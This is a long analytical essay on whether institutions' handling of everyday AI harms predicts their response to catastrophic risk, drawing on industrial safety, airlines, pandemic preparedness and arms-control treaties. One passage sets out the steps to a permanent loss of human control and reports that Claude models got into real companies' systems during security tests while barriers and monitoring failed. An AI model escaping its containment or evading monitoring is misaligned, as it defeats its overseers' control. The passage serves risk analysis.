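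African governments provide a useful check because they have given current harms priority over catastrophic risks. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 official speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. When officials discussed risk in these documents, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs, and said little about concentrated power or AI systems that pursue their own goals. Nigeria's strategy, for instance, has a formal framework for assessing risks but contains little about long-term dangers.

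Iluobe and Selvan point out that near-term harms are easier to see and often affect politicians personally, through deepfakes, for example. Governments can also address some of these harms through national law, whereas foreign companies develop nearly all frontier models. The US government acted on hacking because its own networks were at risk and the developers were American. In both cases, governments paid most attention to dangers they could see and influence. However, the African evidence comes from written government strategies, which may never become policy.

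These differences weaken the argument from a general lack of capacity. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an institution's behaviour reflects a single general capacity or separate causes for each problem. She expects the institution to treat the two problems very differently 20% of the time if there is a general capacity, and 50% of the time if there are separate causes. After seeing one clear difference, she lowers her probability of a general capacity from 50% to 29%. In the earlier example of strong and weak institutions, there were even odds that an institution's strength carried over to a new problem, and one failure lowered its chance of success there from 45% to 34%. That 34% is the average of a 23% chance if strength carries over and a 45% chance if it does not. If the probability that strength carries over is 29% instead of 50%, the chance of success after the failure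 is 0.29 × 23% + 0.71 × 45%, or about 39%.

Pessimists can reply that governments can pass a rule without preventing a catastrophe. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an August 2025 page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that governments had not made anything close to a serious response. It described policymakers who assume that the companies have AI under control, and people in the industry who expect regulation to fix the problem.

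The first of these complaints is partly out of date, because the US government has since shown that it can take a frontier model off the market. But the US review covers hacking, and nothing in the June order would stop a company from training a system the company could not control. The complaint that each side waits for the other has held up better. The order lets developers decide whether to submit their models, while the largest developers have made their promises depend on competitors or on an international agreement that only governments could enforce. Reviewers described the leading Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

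Greater willingness to act may therefore improve the odds less than it seems. Suppose institutions have a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous model, a 40% chance of wanting to act, an 80% chance of agreeing on a response and a 50% chance of carrying it out well. They would succeed 8% of the time, and only 16% of the time if fear of a catastrophe doubled the chance that they wanted to act. To do much better, they would also need reliable tests and competent inspectors, which New York lacked when it enforced its hiring law and Washington apparently lacked when it withdrew Fable 5.

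## Does performance on frequent harms predict performance on rare disasters?

Soares argued from the pandemic as if institutional capacity were a single quantity. If that is right, organisations that are good at preventing small accidents should also be good at preventing large ones. Nobody can test this on AI catastrophes, but factories, mines, airlines and health ministries have decades of records on both small and large failures.

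### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a theory that safety managers still use. After studying about 50,000 incidents, he proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes two ideas that grew out of this ratio. The first is that the ratio holds generally, and the second is that minor and major accidents have similar causes, so a company that removes the causes of minor accidents will also have fewer major ones.

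A steady ratio of minor to serious accidents does not imply that preventing minor accidents will prevent serious ones. A large town may have a fairly steady ratio of colds to heart attacks, but preventing colds would not prevent many heart attacks. Heinrich's ratio is also impossible to check. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio between editions of his book without explanation, and that the original files do not exist.

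Taubitz told Safety+Health that as General Motors' global safety director in the late 1980s, he saw that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with the ones causing sprains and strains. Senior managers were hard to persuade because they believed that driving minor injuries almost to zero would eliminate deaths too.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent, formed a vapour cloud and exploded. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such disasters.

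At the board's urging, BP paid for an independent inquiry led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. BP had greatly reduced personal injuries, and its managers took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel concluded that the injury figures had given BP "a false sense of confidence".

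Five years later, in April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean, lost control of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the resulting explosion killed 11 people. Executives from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The Chemical Safety Board later criticised both companies for concentrating on injury rates instead of the hazards of drilling. Transocean nevertheless told its shareholders that 2010 was its best year for safety, because its injury statistics had been so good.

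Slips and explosions have different causes. A worker may slip on a wet floor, and a company can prevent this with better shoes, handrails and supervision. A refinery usually explodes only after several protections, such as a gauge, an alarm and a relief valve, have failed together. Preventing that takes good design, inspection and maintenance, so a manager can be excellent at preventing slips and poor at preventing explosions.

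The rewards for preventing injuries and preventing explosions also differ. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) notes that a company with fewer injuries soon pays less compensation to workers, but can't easily see what it saved by avoiding an explosion. The paper also cites Andrew Hopkins, who studied a fatal fire at an Esso plant in Australia and argues that companies focus on what they measure and neglect the rest.

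But these companies attracted attention because they had disasters. Many refineries have reduced injuries and never exploded, so a fair test has to include them.

### Chemical plants, building sites and mines

Elliott and colleagues compared 1,086 American sites that stored dangerous chemicals, using records from 1996 to 2000. They counted an accident as major if it killed someone, damaged the environment, caused at least $100,000 of property damage, or forced people to evacuate or shelter. Sites that had a major accident had fewer everyday injuries and illnesses, with 2.6 per 100 workers a year compared with 3.5 at the other sites.

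This was mostly because the sites did different work. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small stores of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and much larger hazards. After the researchers adjusted for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on each site, they found no statistically significant relationship in either direction. Sites with very high injury rates may have had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but chance could explain the difference. Only 53 sites had a major accident, so the researchers could have missed a modest link.

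Construction seems to fit the same pattern. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) reports no association between injury rates and deaths in 15 years of records from ten construction companies. The industry alliance that funded the research also supplied the data. The researchers estimated that 96% to 98% of the variation in injury rates was random. For example, if a company of 100 people has one recordable injury in a year, its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries a year.

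That randomness also weakens the finding about deaths. A figure that is almost all noise cannot predict anything well, even an outcome with the same causes. Statisticians call the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences its reliability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose that companies' real abilities to prevent injuries and to prevent deaths correlate at 0.8, but the records of each have a reliability of only 0.1. The observed correlation would then be 0.08, which is too small to distinguish from zero in most studies.

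The best evidence for Heinrich comes from mining. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) followed 24,910 American mines from 2006 to 2017. Each additional near miss in one year was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal accident at the same mine the next year, so ten more would correspond to odds about a third higher (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). Each additional injury that needed medical treatment but no time off was associated with 4% higher odds. The near misses were often dangerous events, such as roof falls, floods and gas ignitions, that happened to hurt no one.

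Part of the relationship may come from differences between types of mine. The researchers adjusted for hours worked but not for mine type, and nearly half of the mines produced sand and gravel. An underground coal mine may have more near misses and more deaths than one of these because the work is more dangerous, even if its managers are just as competent. The study is also better evidence about individual deaths than about disasters, because most of the fatal accidents killed only one person, and the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29, counted as a single fatal event.

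The evidence for the triangle itself was weaker. In an earlier study of more than 25,000 mines, Yorio and Moore found that more severe injuries predicted deaths better than milder ones did, as Heinrich's theory suggests, but the pattern depended on how they divided injuries by severity. In the later study, permanently disabling injuries, the most severe category short of death, did not significantly predict fatal accidents.

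### Airlines

In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested whether airlines with many small failures also had a higher risk of passenger deaths. They compared the major American jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. For each, they calculated the number of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures and the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die.

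| Type of non-fatal event | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All the correlations were negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events had a slightly lower risk of death. The correlation was most negative for serious accidents, which one might expect to be the best warning of a crash. Barnett (1997) had already pointed out in *Up Where We Belong* that leaving out minor events made the count a worse measure of the risk.

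These correlations are weak evidence that airlines with more small failures are safer, or that small failures and safety are unrelated. There were only about ten airlines of this size, and with ten, a correlation must be above about 0.63 or below about -0.63 to be statistically significant. Crashes were also too rare to show which airline was the most dangerous. Barnett and Wang found that USAir accounted for more than half of the losses among the established national airlines between 1987 and 1996, weighting each crash by the share of passengers it killed. Even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would have been an 11% chance of one having a share at least that large. In the previous decade, USAir's passengers had faced about a fifth of the risk on the other airlines.

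At about the same time, the US aviation regulator's *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index* similarly reported little or no statistical evidence that incidents, inspection results or penalties predicted an individual airline's accidents. It also noted that an airline may improve after a bad inspection. The inspection will then look like a poor predictor even though it found a real danger, because the airline removed the danger before it caused an accident.

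Older data do suggest a link. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* found that among 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, the less profitable ones had higher rates of both accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. Financial trouble could be a shared cause of both, much as Brauner and Chan think competitive pressure is for current AI harms and catastrophic risks. Rose's data covered thirty years and more airlines, which made such a pattern easier to detect.

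*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that airlines improved their procedures after accidents, including other airlines' accidents. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), they improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of a major risk. Airlines may therefore have been ignoring useful warnings. The study did not repeat Barnett and Wang's comparison of which airlines were most dangerous.

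### Countries before and during Covid-19

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. Within a few months both were struggling with Covid-19, and the United States eventually recorded more than a million deaths, the most of any country.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier studies found the heaviest losses in the best-prepared countries but did not fully account for two differences between countries. Better-prepared countries tend to have older populations, and Covid-19 was much more dangerous to old people. They also tend to record deaths more completely. Suppose 10,000 people die in one country and 12,000 in another with the same population. If the first records 90% of its deaths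 and the second only 50%, their official totals are 9,000 and 6,000, and the country with fewer deaths appears to have done worse.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how the result changes with each correction. A ratio above 1 means that countries with higher scores had higher death rates, and a ratio below 1 means they had lower ones.

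| Deaths counted | Ratio after 100 days | Ratio after 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Officially reported | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Total, including unreported | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Total, adjusted for age | 0.84 | 0.90 |

After both corrections, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths. The 300-day result is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.81 to 1.00, where 1.00 would mean no relationship. Ledesma and colleagues also found significantly lower excess mortality in better-prepared countries after adjusting for age, according to the GHS Index website. Some of these researchers had worked on the index, so their assessments were not fully independent.

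The corrected results suggest that ordinary health capacity carries over to a rare disaster. This makes sense because much of the work is the same. A laboratory that tests for measles can learn to test for a new virus, and hospitals treat patients in both cases. But the index assessed countries' capacities more than their record on small outbreaks, and it was a better guide to a government's ability to respond than to its leaders' willingness to do so. The American example shows that a high score did not guarantee a good response.

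AI companies' records can mislead in the same way as official death counts, because a company that never looks for intrusions by its models will appear to have fewer of them.

### Governments as a whole

Measures of government quality seem to support the one-quantity model much more strongly. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate more than 200 countries and territories on six aspects of government. Four of these are effectiveness, quality of regulation, rule of law and control of corruption, and their scores correlate at about 0.9 with one another. If the scores are accurate, a country that is good at one of the four is very likely to be good at the others.

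However, the scores rely largely on the opinions of experts, businesses and households. Someone who thinks well of a country because it is rich and orderly may give it good marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Suppose that two real abilities have a correlation of only 0.3, and that general impressions cause as much variation in each score as the real ability does. The two scores will then have a correlation of 0.65, since half of the variation in each comes from the same impression:

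(0.3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.65

Laura Langbein and Stephen Knack questioned in 2010 whether the World Bank's six indicators measure six different things at all.

A worldwide correlation is also a weaker guide to the few governments that oversee frontier AI than it appears, because much of the correlation comes from differences between rich, stable countries and poor ones at war. Suppose that two abilities have a correlation of 0.9 across all countries, but that rich countries vary only 30% as much on the first ability. If the relationship between the two abilities is otherwise the same, the correlation among rich countries is 0.53.

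Measuring results instead of opinions avoids the halo effect and can reveal large differences within one government. Barnett and Wang found no significant difference between the safety of American jet airlines and those of other rich countries. But Americans are more than four times as likely as people in Britain to die on the roads, partly because they drive more. The US Department of Transportation contains the agencies responsible for both aviation and vehicle safety, but we could not have learned much about its performance on one from its performance on the other.

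These correlations also compare general qualities of government, such as control of corruption, more than performance in particular policy areas. Even an accurate correlation of 0.9 between two such qualities would not show whether a government that regulates hiring software badly will also regulate dangerous models badly.

### When a small failure is informative

The strongest link in these industries was in mining, where many of the small failures were early stages of a fatal accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes near accidents as events that did no harm but could have done so under slightly different circumstances. The relationship between such an event and a disaster can be written as:

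rate of disasters = rate of near accidents × P(the remaining protections fail)

Suppose a mine has 20 small gas ignitions a year, and one in 1,000 grows into an explosion that kills most of the workers underground. The mine can expect a disaster about every 50 years. If managers halve the number of ignitions and keep the other protections in place, they can expect one about every 100 years. Halving the number of sprained ankles instead would not change the risk of an explosion.

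An AI agent breaking out of a test involves some of the same steps as a permanent loss of human control. For people to lose control permanently, a system would have to do something its developers did not want, get past the barriers around it, avoid detection and then prevent people from stopping it. When Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests, both the barriers and the monitoring failed, and both would also be needed to stop a more dangerous system. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the first step because of the setup error in the tests. They provide no evidence about the last step, because no model tried to prevent a shutdown.

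Even ten thousand false face-recognition matches would be very weak evidence about the chance of a terrorist using AI to cause a pandemic, because the two harms happen through different steps. If every check after a false match fails, an innocent person goes to prison. A terrorist using an AI model would have to get past its safeguards, obtain biological material, produce the pathogen and spread it, and the accuracy of face recognition affects none of those steps.

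Failures on frequent harms and on rare disasters could still have a shared cause, as airline accidents and incidents apparently did in Rose's study. A government that underfunds all its regulators might have too few people to check police software or to check whether a model can help make weapons. But a forecaster who suspects this would learn more from finding out how many inspectors the government has assigned to dangerous models, and whether they can recognise one, than from looking at wrongful arrests.

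## How often dangerous technologies and global threats have been governed well

Governments have used laws, treaties and inspections against dangerous technologies for more than a century, and how often they have succeeded depends heavily on which attempts a forecaster counts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for international AI rules that draw on arms control, civil aviation, the UN's climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and bodies that set financial standards. Each of these belongs to a class of past cases with its own success rate.

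### What evaluations of treaties have found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the 82 higher-quality ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their signatories intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. The worst results came from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

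The studies measured very different outcomes, such as trade flows and child health, so the researchers put the results on one scale by converting each to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-statistic measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how much the effect mattered, so a large study of a trivial rise in trade can have a higher z-statistic than a small study of a treaty that saved many lives. The comparisons between policy areas and between enforcement mechanisms are fairly trustworthy, because the team had announced them in a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

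The review covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. More than 250,000 treaties exist, and *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental agreements, mistakenly describes the review as an analysis of all of them. Researchers study the treaties for which they can get data. Customs offices record trade every year, for example, but no comparable data exist on wars that were avoided. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many treaties may look ineffective because too few rigorous studies exist.

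The review also left out every treaty between only two countries, including most of the agreements that limited US and Soviet nuclear missiles. Its average for security treaties is therefore little help in forecasting whether the United States and China could agree on limits for AI.

Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Adding penalties to a weak treaty might still not strengthen it. Countries may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, and that intention would then explain both the penalties and the good results.

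Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to be more effective, which is mildly encouraging for AI because few countries have frontier AI companies. Treaties had larger effects when countries signed them than when they ratified them. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman interprets this as a sign that treaties work more through social pressure than through law. Another possible explanation is that governments sign treaties when they are already changing their policies.

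A treaty can easily get credit for a change that was already under way. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compared cigarette consumption before and after countries adopted the convention in 2003. Consumption was already falling worldwide, and the decline did not speed up significantly afterwards. The policies that the convention recommends work when governments carry them out, so the treaty's weakness was its limited effect on what governments did.

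In a *Nature* commentary, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater agree that most environmental treaties have been ineffective, but attribute this to negotiators having designed many of them for a different era and more manageable problems. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* connects their argument to the UN talks on plastic pollution, which collapsed for a second time in August 2025. If Kim and Bridgewater are right, the base rate for environmental treaties mixes easy problems with hard ones, and a forecaster should decide which kind AI resembles before using that rate.

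### Slow harms and late warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collected 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, radiation and overfishing. The agency asked experts when the first credible scientific warning came and when regulators acted on it. The gap was usually years or decades, and in some cases more than a century.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust consisted of sharp, jagged particles that injured people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, and the European Union followed a year later. U.S. regulators did not announce a ban on its remaining uses until March 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* Disease from asbestos can take decades to appear, which helped hide the damage. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg,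 describes a London surgeon who died at 47 from a cancer caused by asbestos, after breathing dust from damaged pipe insulation in tunnels under his hospital.

Leaded petrol was a worse failure of motivation, because the danger was familiar and an alternative existed. In the early 1920s General Motors needed an additive to stop its new engines from knocking, and chose a lead compound over alcohol, which was likely to be much less profitable. In October 1924, five workers at one plant that made the compound died within days, and 35 others developed severe neurological symptoms. General Motors had paid a government bureau to test the compound on animals, on condition that the compound's manufacturer could comment on and approve the drafts, and the bureau found no danger to the public.

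At a government conference in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years after this warning, according to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. At the peak in the mid-1970s, cars released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and about the same amount in Europe. American regulators acted partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new limits on other pollutants.

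The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* recalls the conclusion of the agency's preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. The costs of prevention are usually immediate and fall on a known group, while the harms of doing nothing come later and fall on many people. Of the four steps of institutional capacity, institutions failed mostly at wanting to act.

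But we cannot use these histories to estimate how often institutions ignore warnings. The second volume of the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes most of its cases as "false negatives", in which nobody acted on an early warning. Such a collection is still a good source on how long delays last.

The second volume also looked for the opposite mistake, regulation of a danger that did not exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, gathered 88 alleged examples, most of them from a few works critical of regulation. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the danger was not real. Four cases qualified:

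- the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States
- saccharin
- food irradiation
- a disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and another third were still uncertain. The rest included alarms that no regulator acted on, such as the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. If we count only the real risks and the four confirmed false alarms, about 12% of the alarms were false. If every uncertain case proved harmless, the figure would rise to 53%. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare therefore depends on how they treat the uncertain cases. Most of their cases involve products and chemicals that people had already encountered, so they are a poor guide to warnings about AI systems that do not exist yet.

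### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, and it has since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries. Most countries that remained bound by their targets met them, but the United States never ratified the agreement and world emissions continued to rise.

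The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the two agreements in 2007, using estimates of what each would cost the United States and how much Americans would gain. The figures are in billions of dollars, though from different base years:

| American choice | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join Montreal with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Cut CFCs alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
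| Join Kyoto with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Meet the Kyoto target alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

Cutting CFCs would have been worth it for the United States even if no other country had joined, mainly because it would prevent skin cancers, so American negotiators did not need to trust other countries. Kyoto's estimated costs to the United States were 27 times the benefits even if every other member kept its promises, partly because developing countries had no limits. The Senate had already voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries.

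These estimates explain American policy better than they measure the value of the two agreements. Kyoto's benefits look small partly because the economists who made the estimate expected moderate warming to do little damage in the United States. The agreement would look much better if they had expected more damage or given more weight to harm in other countries. The ozone analysis runs to 2165, and nobody can know skin cancer rates that far ahead.

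The negotiators also designed the Montreal Protocol well. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out costly, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

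Restrictions on frontier AI would resemble the Kyoto Protocol in that a country that stopped development alone would immediately give up money and military power, while its rivals could continue to create the danger. They would be more like the Montreal Protocol if developers could sell a safer substitute that did the same work, or if leaders came to believe that their country's AI was likely to kill their own citizens.

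### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons, and India, which had tested a device. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

Kennedy was warning about what would happen if arms control failed, so the gap could mean that governments acted on his warning or that his forecast was too pessimistic. The main agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. *The NPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the treaty limited the spread of weapons, perhaps significantly, but that we still need to explain how. American security guarantees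 also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

The base rate again depends on which countries are counted. Of more than 180 countries that joined the NPT as non-nuclear states, only North Korea has since built a bomb, a failure rate of about 0.5%. But most of those countries never tried. Roughly 20 states have seriously pursued a nuclear weapon, and ten of them built one, a failure rate of about 50%. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006, so the treaty may have caused some delay even there.

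*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that, for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had some. This record would not include violations that inspectors missed. Inspections could be very intrusive. Under the first START treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could stay at some of each other's facilities around the clock and search every vehicle large enough to hold a banned item (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

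The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the programme's scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

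Efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the proposed text. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that lawyers generally read such agreements as technology-neutral. The convention would therefore cover a pathogen designed with an AI model's help, but it still has no way to find one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, created an inspectorate. Member countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed all of them under supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. The delay came mostly from the difficulty of destroying the weapons safely, and it was visible to inspectors, unlike the Soviet biologists' violations.

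Inspections did not stop Syria's government, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile but went on using chemical weapons against civilians. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that Bashar al-Assad faced minimal consequences from other governments. It also explains that states mostly enforce arms control by threatening to break the agreement themselves if others do. That threat works between two nuclear powers, since each can rebuild its missiles if the other cheats, but it did not work against Syria because no government was going to respond with chemical weapons of its own.

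This may explain why oversight made no detectable difference in the review by Hoffman and colleagues, while inspections seem so important in nuclear arms control. Finding a violation changes behaviour only if somebody responds to it. It also suggests a weakness in relying on reciprocity for AI, because if one country secretly trained a system it could not control, a rival's threat to do the same would only add to the danger.

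Agreements can also end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which both sides intended to last indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Even a successful agreement on AI might have to last much longer than these did.

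### The Y2K repair

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so engineers feared that the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and shut down banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more to check and correct the programs. There were few serious failures, but one laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

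It is hard to tell whether the Y2K repairs were excellent prevention or an expensive overreaction. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the European Environment Agency considered Y2K a possible false alarm that deserved study. Countries such as Italy spent much less than the United States and also had few serious problems, but they may have benefited from repairs that international software companies had made for everyone. A quiet New Year's Day was likely under either explanation, so by itself it is almost no evidence for one over the other.

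Even if the danger was real, Y2K was one of the easier cases. Everybody knew the deadline years in advance. A company could find the faults by setting its clocks forward. It owned the programs that needed repair and would have suffered if they failed. No company had to stop selling a profitable product, and none needed its rivals to act first.

### Failing on one danger while acting on another

The cases differ in more than the size of the danger:

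| Harm | Type | Cost of the fix | Who paid | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | Diffuse | Moderate | Producers and builders | Easy for products, slow for disease | British ban after a century |
| Leaded petrol | Diffuse | Low | Refiners and drivers | Easy | Phase-out after 50 to 70 years |
| CFCs | Diffuse, potentially catastrophic | Low | Producers, with aid for poor countries | Good | 98% phased out |
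| Greenhouse gases under Kyoto | Diffuse, potentially catastrophic | High | Energy users in rich countries | Fairly good | World emissions rose |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Catastrophic | Low for most states, high for some | States that gave up the option | Good after reforms | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Catastrophic | Low | Armed forces | None | Large secret Soviet programme |
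| Chemical weapons | Mass casualties | Tens of billions of dollars | Taxpayers | Good | Declared stocks destroyed, Syria cheated |
| Y2K | Feared as catastrophic | Over $300 billion | Owners of computers | Good | Few serious failures |

Between 1963 and 1975, the United States signed the ban on most nuclear tests, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first limits on long-range missiles and the Biological Weapons Convention. It also ended its own biological weapons programme. In the same years, leaded petrol remained on sale there and lead emissions approached their peak. This record does not fit well with the idea that institutional capacity is a single quantity, because governments that failed on a diffuse harm would then usually have failed on catastrophic ones at the same time.

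In July 1991 the American and Soviet presidents signed the first START treaty, which cut their countries' long-range nuclear weapons. That October a US court overturned most of an asbestos ban that regulators had issued two years earlier. The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons before it banned the remaining uses of asbestos.

Governments also did not treat all catastrophic risks alike. The Soviet Union worked with the United States to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while secretly breaking the ban on biological ones. Soviet leaders benefited from keeping nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands, and they did not expect to be caught making anthrax.

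These pairs weaken the claim that failure carries over from one problem to another, but they count signing a treaty as success, which is generous. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, when countries signed the NPT, and about 70,000 in 1986. A pessimist could fairly say that the superpowers limited other countries' weapons while making their own more dangerous. By that standard, governments failed on lead and the arms race at the same time.

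Comparing more countries makes lead even less useful for prediction. In the 1960s nearly every industrial country sold leaded petrol, including Sweden, which gave up its plans for a nuclear weapon, and France, which built one. A failure that almost all governments share has a likelihood ratio close to 1. To learn from a diffuse harm, a forecaster needs one that some governments handled much better than others, and must then check whether those governments also did better on catastrophic risks.

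The good outcomes in the table differ from the bad ones mostly in whether the people who had to act gained from acting, and whether others could see if they had acted. Lead is the main exception, since the fix was cheap and easy to check but the companies that profited also controlled most of the research. AI has an awkward mix of these features. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares AI's possible danger with that of nuclear and biological weapons, and compares the cost of environmental rules with the economic benefits a country might give up by limiting AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* expresses "qualified optimism" about verification, at least for AI that requires enormous amounts of computing power, but smaller systems would be much harder to find.

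### Famous cases, luck and survival

Eight cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and they were chosen because they are famous, which favors disasters and dramatic rescues over quiet successes. In 1995, for example, governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them on a large scale, and few people remember the ban because very few soldiers were blinded.

Luck matters most for nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the chance of war had been 1% a year, which is a serious risk, the chance of getting through 77 years would still have been 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 93%, only about twice as high, so the absence of war is weak evidence that the annual risk was the lower of the two.

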